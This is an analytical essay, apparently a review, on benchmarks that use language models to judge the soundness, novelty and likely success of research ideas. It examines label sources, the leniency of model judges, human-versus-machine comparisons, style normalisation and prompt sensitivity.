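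In another case, the proposal contained enough information for the models to find the fault. FreeLM is a small language model meant to handle many tasks without extra training for each one. Its reviewers objected that the team had trained it on data from the tasks used to test it, while rivals such as GPT-3 had no such advantage. The proposal's first experiment tests FreeLM on seven tasks, and a later one removes two of those seven from the training data to see how well the model copes without them. Those two tasks must have been in the original training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro praised the later experiment as especially strong and approved the plan.

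The benchmark counts approving the FreeLM plan and approving the speech proposal as the same error, though a model that approves the FreeLM plan has missed something and one that approves the speech proposal may only lack information.

### Too lenient or too strict

Ho and colleagues tested twelve models, the newest from early 2026, with two prompts. The standard prompt asks for a step-by-step justification and then a verdict of "low" or "high". The strict prompt tells the model to choose "low" unless there is clear evidence of rigour. A good judge would have small numbers in the "unsound" columns and large ones in the "sound" columns:

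| Model | Standard prompt: unsound passed | Sound passed | Strict prompt: unsound passed | Sound passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 23.6% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.1% |

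With the standard prompt, the models passed 74.0% of the proposals labelled unsound. The strict prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models then rejected nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal in the benchmark.

On average, the models passed sound proposals 18 percentage points more often than unsound ones with the standard prompt and 16 points more often with the strict one, so strictness hardly changed how well they told the two apart. Individual models changed much more. With the strict prompt, the gap grew from 25 to 39 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 18 to 37 for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 39 to zero for GPT-5.4. Some models can therefore distinguish sound plans from unsound ones better than the 74% figure suggests, but they set the passing threshold in the wrong place. Asking which of two proposals is sounder would avoid this problem.

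The choice of verdicts may also encourage leniency. The standard prompt describes "low" as vague, trivial or fundamentally flawed and "high" as a strong contribution, with nothing in between. GPT-5.4 listed several doubts about FreeLM, then rated the plan closer to "high" than to "low". The strict prompt has the opposite problem, because it tells the model to prefer "low" if information is incomplete. The extraction prompt had told another model to leave out anything uncertain, so a strict judge may reject a good plan because of details omitted during extraction.

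Ho and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the leniency. Models whose training data ended before the 2026 submissions passed unsound proposals from that year about as often as older proposals, so memory of the papers is not the cause. Training a model to follow instructions might make it too agreeable, but it made no difference in the one model they tested before and after such training. Larger models weren't stricter either. The Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters passed more unsound proposals than the one with 2 billion.

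The models do detect gross errors. When the team took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But a plan to test a speech system on medical images, for example, is much easier to reject than one like FreeLM's, where the reader has to connect two experiments.

### How often experts confirm the borrowed labels

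In the best check on these labels, 327 proposals each went to one expert, who saw only the proposal and judged whether it was sound. The models passed 64.8% of the proposals that these experts called unsound.

Changing the labels made almost no difference to the error. On the 327 proposals that the experts judged, the models passed 65.3% of those with low labels from reviewers, and the error with the experts' labels was 64.8%. The 74.0% error is higher because it covers all 1,099 proposals.

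Ho and colleagues don't state how often the two kinds of label agree, but their published percentages fit only one set of counts:

| | Expert: sound | Expert: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: sound | 69 | 50 | 119 |
| Reviewers: unsound | 17 | 191 | 208 |
| Total | 86 | 241 | 327 |

The labels agree on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. Two judges assigning verdicts at random in the same proportions would agree on 56%, so the borrowed labels contain information about the proposals.

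The less common kind of disagreement, in which experts thought a proposal was sound but reviewers had marked the paper down, occurred in only 17 of 208 cases (8%). These cases are the most like the invented language project, in which reviewers disliked a paper that had a good plan. Relying on the soundness score rather than acceptance probably helped keep them uncommon.

The opposite disagreement is much more common, with experts calling 50 of the 119 proposals (42%) from well-rated papers unsound. The extraction may have left out a control or another detail that was in the full paper, or good results may have made reviewers more forgiving. The experts may also have been harsher overall, since they called 74% of the proposals unsound, while reviewers had marked down 64% of the papers. Because only one expert judged each proposal, nobody can tell how many of these 50 verdicts a second expert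 would have confirmed.

The criticism that models are too lenient holds whether reviewers or experts supply the labels. The models passed 63% of the 191 proposals that both groups considered unsound. The criticism that models given the strict prompt reject good work is less certain when it relies on reviewers' labels, because some of that work may not look good in its extracted form. But these models passed only 33% of the proposals that both groups considered sound.

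### Reviews and citations as rival labels

Xin and colleagues built IdeaRewardBench from two kinds of existing labels and a small set of idea pairs that people judged directly. Half of those pairs compare a human idea with a machine-generated one.

The review labels come from NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026. The benchmark contains 1,580 pairs, each made up of an accepted and a rejected paper from the same conference and research area whose average review scores differ by at least half a point. It also contains 285 sets of four papers, ranging from one chosen for a talk or special mention to a clear rejection.

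The citation labels come from papers released between January 2025 and July 2026. The team compares only papers on very similar topics that came out within three months of each other and don't cite one another. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so the team adjusts the counts. If *C*(*p*) is a paper's number of citations and *D*(*p*) the number of days since its release, then

*C*norm(*p*) = (*C*(*p*) / *D*(*p*)) × *D*max

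where *D*max is the age in days of the oldest paper in the group. Suppose paper A has 60 citations after 300 days and paper B has 20 after 250. A keeps its 60, and B gets (20 / 250) × 300 = 24, the number it would have after 300 days at the same pace. A paper wins a pair if its adjusted count is at least twice the other's and it has at least 30 actual citations, so A wins.

The adjustment multiplies both counts by the same *D*max, so the ratio depends only on citations per day. It assumes that citations arrive at a steady pace, but a new paper usually gets few at first because other researchers need time to write papers that cite it. This puts the newer paper in a pair at a slight disadvantage.

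A more serious problem is that people cite papers for many reasons besides the idea. One set of four papers, all about training language models to reason, has citation counts of 503, 97, 24 and 7. The most cited paper describes a deliberately simple training recipe and stresses the need for a reproducible one. Many of its citations may come from researchers who used the recipe or compared their own work with it. The paper with 7 citations proposes a memory of past successes and failures for very small models. This may be the more original idea, but it would interest fewer people.

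### Do the labels match what people think of the ideas?

To check the labels, two AI researchers ranked the extracted ideas in 200 pairs and sets of four without seeing the verdicts. After discussion, their top choice matched the label 84.5% of the time. Agreement was similar whether the labels came from reviews or citations. It was also similar for pairs and sets of four, although guessing would match the label only 25% of the time in a set of four.

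This is surprisingly high. Before any discussion, the two researchers agreed on 80.5% of their top choices, whereas experts in other studies agreed on 56–57% of comparisons. The wide gaps in review scores and citations must have made the choices easier. The researchers may also have recognised some well-known papers even though names had been removed, or noticed the same traces of success that a model could exploit. One had a little over a year of research experience and the other a little over three, so the pilot doesn't show that a broader panel would do as well.

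If the 84.5% is right, the models have a lot of room to improve. These are results for some of the 23 existing systems that the team tested, and for the model it trained:

| Judge | Review pairs | Citation pairs | Best of four, reviews | Best of four, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 32.1% | 30.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 60.6% | 58.1% | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 29.2% | 34.1% |
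| SciJudge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 24.5% | 31.8% |
| IdeaReward (trained on Qwen3-8B) | 67.8% | 72.4% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Ordinary language models score near 60% on pairs. Part of this modest success might not require judging the ideas. Xin and colleagues tested a rule that chooses the proposal mentioning more existing methods to compare against. It was right for 57.0% of review pairs, one point less than GPT-5.5, but for only 44.0% of citation pairs, so a careful-looking plan seems to help with reviewers but not with citations.

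SciJudge provides similar evidence. It was trained to predict which of two abstracts would attract more citations, and it outperformed every other existing system on citation pairs but was close to chance on review pairs. Reviews and citations evidently reflect different qualities, so a high score on one is weak evidence of good judgement in general.

IdeaReward reached 68% on review pairs and 72% on citation pairs with a model far smaller than GPT-5.5. The team trained it on 19,670 pairs, mostly of older papers with the same two kinds of label. Its accuracy shows that the labels follow learnable patterns, but those patterns may not reflect the quality of ideas. The model could have learned which topics and styles of experiment reviewers favour, or which kinds of paper attract citations.

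One test of the trained model, IdeaReward, is to have it choose among new ideas, which have no reviews or citations. For each of 60 topics, IdeaReward and GPT-5.5 each picked the best of seven machine-written ideas, and two experts compared their picks. The experts preferred IdeaReward's choice on 19 topics and GPT-5.5's on 11. On the other 30, they had no preference or both models had picked the same idea. The result is encouraging, but a 19 to 11 split could easily be chance (p = 0.20).

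### Letting experiments supply the label

A benchmark can judge ideas by experimental results instead of opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (June 2025), Wen, Si and colleagues built a test in which a judge sees a research goal and two methods and predicts which performed better. The goal might be, for example, to get around a model's safety training, with success measured on several standard sets of harmful requests.

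Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the methods and their scores from conference papers. To keep conditions equal, the team compared two methods only if the same paper had tested both. Authors often describe a rival method briefly and perhaps unfairly, so the team took the rival's description from the paper that introduced it. Each pair needed results on at least three benchmarks, and the method that did better on most of them won.

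A label based on numbers can still be wrong if a model misreads a table. Students who checked the test pairs against the papers found that the model's most common mistake was confusing whether a higher or lower number was better. A high attack success rate, for example, is good in a paper about attacks but bad in a paper about defences. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of sampled labels that were wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

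Wen and colleagues trained their main model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The final test contained 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. The model correctly predicted the winner in 77% of them. Without the training on earlier pairs, it scored 51.9%, about the same as the reasoning model o3.

The team understates these untrained scores by describing them as no better than guessing. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%. If inconsistent answers received half a point, GPT-4.1's score could be anywhere from 52% to 76%, depending on how many of its errors were inconsistencies. The training clearly helped, but some of the improvement may have come from learning to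 ignore the order.

### Are models better than experts at predicting results?

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. The researchers judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority vote of five researchers was right for 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained system was right for 64.4%.

The experts judged 22 pairs correctly and the system judged 29 correctly. A difference of seven pairs is too small to establish that the system is better, although the system was at a disadvantage because it had to give the same answer whichever way each pair was ordered. The system did worse on these pairs than on the full test, so they seem to have been unusually difficult.

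Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins. The chance rate is this high because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. The little agreement the experts had beyond chance didn't help them predict the winner.

Wen and colleagues also report a higher figure for people, 60.0%, which counts only the best expert on each topic. However, they chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best score among them would average about 69%, so 60.0% doesn't show special skill.

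Another test was closer to choosing among new proposals. Researchers recruited by Si's team had carried out 35 ideas but not published them, and when the system compared ideas from this set, it was right 63.6% of the time. In the study of 43 executed projects, experts' scores before the work had almost no relation to the scores afterward, so even a modest ability to predict outcomes would be valuable. But 35 ideas are too few to be confident that the system can predict them.

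### Public leaderboards

Mule and colleagues took their results from Papers with Code, a website that listed the best scores on many benchmarks. They rescaled the scores on each leaderboard from 0 for the worst entry to 1 for the best, then paired entries whose scores were clearly different, which gave them 11,488 pairs. A trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small model, picked the higher-scoring entry in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

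A second version that explains its reasoning before answering reached 71.35%, about six points below the first. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, an abstract of the same work for ICLR 2026, presents such models as transparent filters that would help people oversee automated research. However, a convincing explanation may not be the real basis for the prediction.

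Leaderboard labels are less reliable than those from within a single paper. Two teams may differ in computing power, training data or how carefully they tuned their systems, so the better score doesn't always belong to the better idea. Wen and colleagues avoided comparisons across papers for this reason.

The main test also isn't strictly a forecast, because Mule and colleagues divided the ideas from each period between training and testing, so the model could learn from papers as recent as the ones in the test. It might have learned which techniques eventually succeeded and used that to judge older pairs of ideas. This is less of a concern because the team reports that the model also does well on a separate set of pairs from 2024 onward in other fields and on the test by Wen and colleagues.

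### What a winning score leaves out

Experimental results are firmer labels than reviews or citations because they don't depend on whether people like the method or the paper. They also measure the same method that the judge reads about, and anyone with the code can check them.

But the score still measures one team's implementation. Authors have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the new method may win for reasons missing from its description. A judge could then do well by guessing which method is newer and picking it. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found their system about as accurate when the older method had won, so it doesn't seem to rely on that shortcut.

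The missing failures are harder to correct for. Researchers rarely write papers about ideas that did badly from the start, and they don't add them to leaderboards. Even the losing methods in these tests were usually good enough to publish. A laboratory choosing among new proposals faces many that won't work at all, and nobody has measured whether a model trained on comparisons between published methods can recognise them.

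Predicting which idea will win a comparison also doesn't show whether the comparison matters. A judge trained this way might correctly predict that agreement across languages will beat a model's stated confidence on trivia questions, but it wouldn't assess whether the gain justifies asking every question in four languages, or whether somebody has already published the method. It also has no basis for judging work without an agreed measure of success, which includes most theory and much of the safety research that motivated TASTE.

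## Comparing extracted human ideas with newly generated ones

Most benchmarks with borrowed labels compare ideas that a model extracted from papers, so extraction errors can affect any of the ideas. In comparisons between people and machines, a model often extracts the human idea from a finished paper but generates the machine idea directly from a prompt that asks for something new. If the judge prefers one of them, the reason could be the idea itself or the way its description was produced.

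### What differs besides the idea

Suppose a judge compares the invented language project, extracted from its published paper, with a new AI-generated proposal for detecting guesses. The extracted description lists only the three languages that proved useful and leaves out the method's name. The AI-generated proposal has a catchy acronym, a paragraph on why the work matters, and a dataset that nobody has tried to use.

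Such differences can push the result in either direction. The last column of this table is inference, though studies have measured some of the effects:

| Difference | Extracted human idea | New machine idea | Side it probably helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | The authors have dropped what failed | Untested choices remain | Human |
| Selection | It was good enough to become a paper | It may be the model's first attempt | Human |
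| Lost detail | The extraction may omit a control | The judge sees the whole plan | Machine |
| Wording | The prompt removes claims of success | The model can promote its own idea | Machine |
| Length | Depends on the extraction prompt | Depends on the generation prompt | The longer one |

If every human idea benefits from hindsight, comparing more pairs of human and generated ideas will measure the combined effect of hindsight and quality more precisely, but it won't separate the two.

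### What style normalisation can hide

The 2024 study avoided the largest of these differences because its experts wrote their ideas before anyone had done the research. Si and colleagues still worried about writing style, since people might write more informally and engagingly than a model, or signal their competence through examples and implementation details. They therefore gave the experts and the model the same instructions, template and worked example, then had a model rewrite every proposal in one style. Chenglei Si checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

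This makes it unlikely that the judges favoured the AI ideas because of an obviously machine-like tone. It is weaker evidence that no trace of the source remained, because a small test can easily miss one. For example, if experts get 10 of 20 guesses right, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Judges may also respond to a difference they can't name. A confident, orderly plan might impress someone who doesn't know a machine wrote it.

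Normalisation also preserved each side's choice of content, as intended. The AI proposals were still longer, and if one side tended to include more experiments or motivation, its rewritten proposals did too.

Software can often tell human ideas from machine ideas even after a model has rewritten both. As a kind of style normalisation, Shahriar and colleagues had the same model write a three-paragraph summary of each human idea and of the machine idea for the same problem. They then trained software to recognise the source. Its best score was 92, where guessing would give about 50 and perfect recognition 100. Words such as "hybrid", "adaptive" and "dynamically" were signs of a machine idea.

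The team then put the summaries through four more rounds of rewriting. Each round used a different kind of paraphrase from the one before, such as a short summary, a technical version or a version for non-experts. The best scores fell with every round:

| Version | Best score for recognising the source |
|---|---|
| First summary | 92 |
| After one more rewriting | 83 |
| After two | 72 |
| After three | 67 |
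| After four | 65 |

The final figure of 65 may reflect a real difference in content between human and machine ideas. But the human summaries came from the first two pages of published papers, where authors often announce their results, so the software may instead have learned to recognise traces of a finished paper. In that case, we would learn nothing from the figure about how people think.

Repeatedly paraphrasing an idea to hide its source is also risky. The versions written for non-experts hid the source best, but they leave out technical detail that an expert judge may need. The team checked only 1% of the rewritten ideas by hand, so nobody knows how many kept their original content.

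A shared template doesn't remove hindsight either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *LigBench* that model judges tend to favour ideas described in greater detail, and their benchmark converts both submitted ideas and published papers into the same four fields. One field is the experimental design, which for a published paper describes experiments that somebody managed to run, while the experiments in a new idea may turn out to be impossible.

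### How far presentation can move a model judge

Many of these comparisons use model judges, which can react strongly to presentation. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) took ideas from 600 papers and used DeepSeek-V3 to produce 15 versions of each idea. Some versions changed only the presentation, such as by making the text longer, more confident or more visionary. Others changed the content by removing the substance, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information.

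Changing only the presentation shifted the scores from four general-purpose models by an average of 0.57 points relative to an ordinary paraphrase. Clarity scores shifted the most, by 1.19 points, which is partly justified because wording affects clarity. The 0.70-point shift in feasibility scores is harder to justify, since a grander description doesn't make an experiment easier to run.

In a harder test, the judges scored a good idea in plain language and a poor version of it in persuasive language. On average, they gave the good idea the higher score only 55% of the time, but results varied widely between models. Without any literature to consult, Qwen3.5-4B scored the good idea higher 94% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 1% of the time. Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring raised the average only to 57%.

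Scores may have shifted partly because the rewriting accidentally changed the ideas, though two annotators who checked a sample of the rewritten versions found that 93% kept the original substance. Even modest shifts matter when a laboratory uses the scores to choose projects. Changing the style replaced about 5% of the ideas in the top five and 16% of those in the top thirty.

This sensitivity probably favours AI-generated ideas over human ones, because extraction prompts usually remove confident claims from the human ideas, while a model can include such claims in the ideas it generates.

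A proposal may also lose points for being candid. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents IdeaSpark, a system that develops proposals using patterns from 1,947 conference papers. IdeaSpark has to mark any important claim that comes from the model itself rather than a retrieved source. These marks help a researcher check the plan, but a judge might see them as a weakness. An extracted human idea would seldom need them, because its authors settled their open questions by doing the work.

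Zhao and colleagues compared IdeaSpark only with other machine systems, using 100 research problems from leading ICLR 2026 papers. They normalised the outputs before two model judges assessed them. The judges rated proposals from GPT-5.5 without IdeaSpark as novel but much lower in quality, a combination the team calls "novel-but-empty". There were no human judges, so the result may partly reflect the model judges' scoring biases.

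### Do machines really prefer to combine existing work?

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, used extracted ideas to study what kinds of ideas humans and models tend to have, rather than whose ideas are better. The human ideas came from 11,683 papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from Nature Communications, a natural sciences journal. For each paper, a model picked out about six earlier works that had most directly shaped the idea. Nine models each received the titles and abstracts of these works and proposed one new idea.

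GPT-5.4-mini then assigned each idea to one of seven kinds of opportunity and one of seven kinds of method. An opportunity might be a puzzling result, a missing measurement or a "bridge", meaning separate bodies of work that somebody could connect. A method might be a proof, a new tool or a "synthesis", which unifies existing approaches. The models chose bridges and syntheses far more often than the human authors did:

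| Kind of idea | Human ideas | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, all papers | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Bridge, machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| Bridge, Nature Communications | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Synthesis, all papers | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Synthesis, machine learning | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| Synthesis, Nature Communications | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

Chen and colleagues also reduced each idea to one sentence and recorded its main verb. For two of the models, the verb was "integrate" in 34% of cases, compared with 2% for people. "Replace" was more common for people, at 9% compared with 1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models tend to combine popular techniques, while people more often change one specific part of an existing method.

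A bridge isn't necessarily a bad idea. GPT-5.4-mini flagged only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals as superficial combinations, and rated Sonnet's proposals slightly more specific than the human ideas. The concern is that a laboratory using these models would keep seeing the same kind of proposal.

The prompts could have produced part of this result. The extraction prompt has the model identify the paper's innovation, its departure from earlier work and its key insight. The generation prompt describes the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and specifies that the motivation "should synthesize the research gap".

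Chen and colleagues noticed the problem with the generation prompt and tested a version that says "generating" and "describe" instead. They ran it on two models and the full set of papers. These percentages follow from their published counts:

| | Human ideas | Qwen3-8B, original prompt | Qwen3-8B, revised | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, original prompt | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
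| Bridge | 12.1% | 49.7% | 44.9% | 52.2% | 54.5% |
| Synthesis | 5.1% | 38.7% | 33.7% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The new wording narrowed Qwen3-8B's 38-point gap in bridges by about 5 points and slightly widened DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gap. The word "synthesise" therefore explains little of the result.

The rest of the task may explain more, though the study doesn't test this. Even with the revised prompt, a model receives about six separate papers, has to base its idea only on them, and must explain why they leave room for it. Connecting the papers is the most obvious way to do all of this. The human authors could start from a failed experiment or a colleague's complaint. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-8B's share of bridges from 50% to 71%, possibly because the model followed the instructions more closely.

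The extraction prompt stayed the same in every test. Suppose a paper combines two methods and adds a new component needed to make them work together. A model asked for the innovation and the departure from earlier work may describe the component and hardly mention the combination. The paper itself may have the same emphasis, since reviewers want to know what is new.

One of the study's measurements fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues calculated how evenly each idea's text resembles the earlier works on its list, with higher scores for ideas about equally close to several of them. Human ideas scored 0.72, compared with 0.65 and 0.67 for the two models. By this measure, the human ideas drew on the earlier works at least as broadly as the machine ideas, yet far fewer of them were labeled "bridge". But the lists contain works that a model chose because they had shaped the human idea, which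 could also raise the human score.

The labels need a stricter check. Two authors agreed closely with GPT-5.4-mini's labels on 150 papers, but they could see each label and only had to decide whether it was acceptable. People are more likely to approve a plausible label than to choose it independently.

Models probably do tend to some extent to combine existing work, since the tendency appears in all nine models and remains when the wording changes. Its size is much less certain. An easy test would be to run the machine ideas through the extraction step used for the human ideas, which asks for the innovation, the departure and the key insight, and then label them again. If the share of bridges fell from 50% to 20%, most of the gap would come from how the ideas are described.

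### Can a judge win by recognising the source?

Xin and colleagues included 50 pairs in IdeaRewardBench that each set an extracted human idea against a machine one. The human ideas came from ICLR 2026 submissions. In half of the pairs, the model had received only the paper's topic, and in the other half it had received the research question and motivation. Two experts picked the better idea in each pair. The benchmark also has 50 pairs in which both ideas came from models. The judges' scores on the two sets differ in a revealing way:

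| Judge | Human against machine | Machine against machine |
|---|---|---|
| pair-preference-model-LLaMA3-8B (general reward model) | 8% | 70% |
| PairRM (general reward model) | 12% | 78% |
| SciJudge | 20% | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 82% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81% | 91% |
| IdeaReward (trained on Qwen3-8B) | 98% | 94% |
| IdeaReward (trained on Llama 3.1 8B) | 100% | 91% |

General reward models learn to predict which chatbot answers people will prefer. On the human-against-machine pairs, the worst of them scored 8%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing its choices would have scored 92%, so something in the text must separate the winning ideas from the losing ones. A model with no special training in research detects it, but usually scores the losing idea higher.

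The scores most likely depend on whether each idea came from a human or a machine. Xin and colleagues attribute the low scores to a bias towards machine-written text. They don't report how often the experts chose the human idea, but this bias can only produce a score of 8% if the experts usually did. If the reward model picked the machine idea every time, the experts must have chosen the human one in 92% of pairs. A judge could then score 92% by recognising the human idea and always choosing it, without considering whether either idea was any good.

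The paper prints only one pair of human and machine ideas, which shows how a judge might tell them apart. Both ideas concern reward models that reason before they decide. The human plan excludes part of a training dataset "due to spurious correlations", which researchers would normally discover only by examining the data. The machine plan introduces a "Structured Reasoning Reward Model (SRRM)" with a "Criteria Discovery Head". An invented acronym is a sign of the machine in this pair, at least, because the anonymisation prompt requires a model to remove any names that the authors had coined from the human idea.

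The prompts also encourage different amounts of detail. The generating models saw a sample answer meant to show how specific to be, and its method was only about 50 words long. In the printed pair, the machine's method is about 135 words long and the human one, condensed from a whole paper, is about 180. Length alone is not a reliable clue, however. A rule that always picked the longer description was right for only 55% of the 100 pairs in the two sets, and a rule that counted the existing methods named for comparison was right for 69%.

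IdeaReward's training data included 826 pairs of a human and a machine idea in which the human idea counted as better by default, without anyone comparing the two. The machine ideas in the training data came from the same prompt templates as those in the test, so the model could have learned to recognize ideas from those templates and score them lower.

To test whether a judge simply picks whichever idea a human wrote, Xin and colleagues took weak human ideas from uncited papers and clearly rejected submissions, generated machine ideas for the same questions, and kept 60 pairs in which they judged the machine idea to be stronger. A judge that always picked the human idea would score zero. The two versions of IdeaReward scored 72% and 77%, which shows that they don't simply pick the human idea.

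But the test doesn't show that the source has no influence. IdeaReward scored 98–100% when the better idea was probably human in most pairs, 91–94% when both ideas came from machines, and 72–77% when the better idea always came from a machine. A judge that relied partly on quality and partly on source would produce the same pattern. This remains an inference, because the three sets may also differ in difficulty. Researchers could test this by rewriting both sides of the 50 pairs with the same prompt, removing coined names, and checking whether the scores fall.

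### A fairer comparison

A better experiment would remove the differences where possible and measure the ones that remain. It could work like this:

1. **Collect human ideas before anyone carries them out.** People and models should receive the same topics, template and word limit. Setting the limit in advance is better than trimming the longer proposals later, because trimming forces someone to decide what each idea can lose. If the system picks its best proposal from many, the human side should also be able to submit its best.
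2. **Rewrite both sides with the same model and prompt.** The model should not be one of those in the comparison. Someone who doesn't know the sources should then check every proposal, including the machine ones, for lost or added content.
3. **Test whether anyone can guess the source.** Separate experts should try, and so should software trained on other proposals that went through the same rewriting. To measure the experts' success to within five percentage points, the test needs nearly 400 independent guesses.
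4. **Have experts choose the better idea, then record their own guesses.** If the machine ideas win only when the expert has identified the source correctly, the preference may have little to do with the ideas.

Even after all this, software might still be able to tell whether an idea came from a person or a model, because the two may propose different kinds of research. Further rewriting would then start to erase the difference the experiment is meant to study. It would be better to report, alongside the main result, how accurately the software guesses the source.

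Existing grant applications and fellowship proposals could supply some of the human ideas. If human ideas are available only as finished papers, an agent could carry out each machine idea and write a paper about it. The same prompt would then extract ideas from both sets of papers, so both sets of ideas would benefit from hindsight. The designers would also have to count any machine ideas that failed in the process.

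## Language models in place of expert judges

Expert verdicts are slow to collect. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a computer science professor took about five hours to compare 30 pairs of research ideas for novelty. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 308 ideas three times each for a total of $2.59. Developers with thousands of ideas to assess will usually choose a model.

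Some model judges score finished ideas, for instance to show that a new generator beats an old one. Others are part of a generator and select which ideas it keeps, as Claude did in the tournament for the 2024 comparison. If the same model also gives the final scores, those scores reward the generator for matching that model's preferences.

Developers often test their judges on human papers, because these come with public reviews. A judge that does well on this test could still overrate weak machine ideas if it rewards fluency, ambition and current terms, because such ideas can have all three. Weak human papers often have visible faults, so the test may not expose this problem.

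### Novelty labels in reviewers' own words

Sternlicht and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, took their novelty labels from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Opus 4.6 searched each review for passages that called the contribution new or not new, such as one reviewer's comment that a proposal was "extremely close to NEAT", an existing method. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with a rating in the top tenth of its area. A paper counted as less novel if the opposite was true on every point.

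A doctoral student checked 50 of the passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47. Only one of those 47 concerned something that the abstract left out. These borrowed labels therefore mostly concern things a judge can see from the abstract alone, unlike many soundness labels.

The team built two sets of 154 pairs of ideas. In one set, both ideas are human. In the other, each novel human idea is paired with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote when given only the name of a research area. Opus 4.6 removed the results from the human abstracts, but nobody edited the machine ideas, because Sonnet 4.5 was told to leave results out. The human and machine texts therefore differ in how they were produced as well as in who had the idea.

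Nobody labelled the machine ideas either. The team assumed that each was less novel than the human idea paired with it, and the professor's 30 pairs tested this assumption. Opus 4.6 had got 25 of them wrong, so the assumption was most likely to fail on them. Without knowing the sources, the professor preferred the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the machine ideas novel.

That is good support, even from one person. But the professor may have recognised the machine's style. The professor also had the same instructions as the model judges, including a warning against stringing familiar methods together. The assumption is also less safe for newer generators, which are more likely to produce ideas that deserve to win.

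### One sentence that changes half the verdicts

The six judges were models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all older than the best models of late 2026. Each judged every pair six times, three times in each order, and the idea it chose more often won. In the figures below, a tie counts as a mistake.

Sternlicht and colleagues changed one design choice at a time. Their standard prompt defines novelty at length and warns against trivial combinations. They also tried three short prompts, adapted from the one that Si and colleagues used for their ranker. One states that conference reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not, and asks which is the novel one. Another leaves out that sentence and simply asks which idea is novel. The last states that reviewers judged one idea *more* novel than the other. These are the accuracies on the pairs of a human and a machine idea, partly calculated from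 the published scores and tie rates:

| Judge | Full criteria | "One novel, one not" | "Which is novel?" | "One more novel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 60.4% | 36.4% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 92.2% | 58.4% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 100.0% | 72.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.0% | 79.2% | 56.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% | 59.7% |

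GPT-5.4 scored almost 53 points lower without the sentence about reviewers. It chose the machine idea in 76 of the 154 pairs, up from 6 with the sentence included, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. This instability doesn't depend on the labels, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

"Which is novel?" is arguably a bad question, since both ideas might be novel or neither. That may explain why Opus 4.6 went from no ties to ties on 27% of the pairs. It doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.4, which tied on only 10% and otherwise chose one idea consistently enough to produce a winner.

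The reviewers' authority can't be the whole explanation either, because the "one more novel" prompt also mentions reviewers, and GPT-5.4 scored only 59.7% with it. The information that one of the ideas is *not* novel seems to be what helps. On pairs of human ideas, the same information changed accuracy by no more than about four points from the standard prompt, so it helps mainly when one idea comes from a machine.

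It may make judges more suspicious of ideas that merely sound new. It might also lead them to look for the machine-written idea, which is always the wrong answer in this set. When the team rewrote both ideas as short plans, Opus 4.6 still scored 96% with the "one novel, one not" prompt. The rewriting makes the wording more alike, but a judge could still recognise the kind of idea a machine tends to produce.

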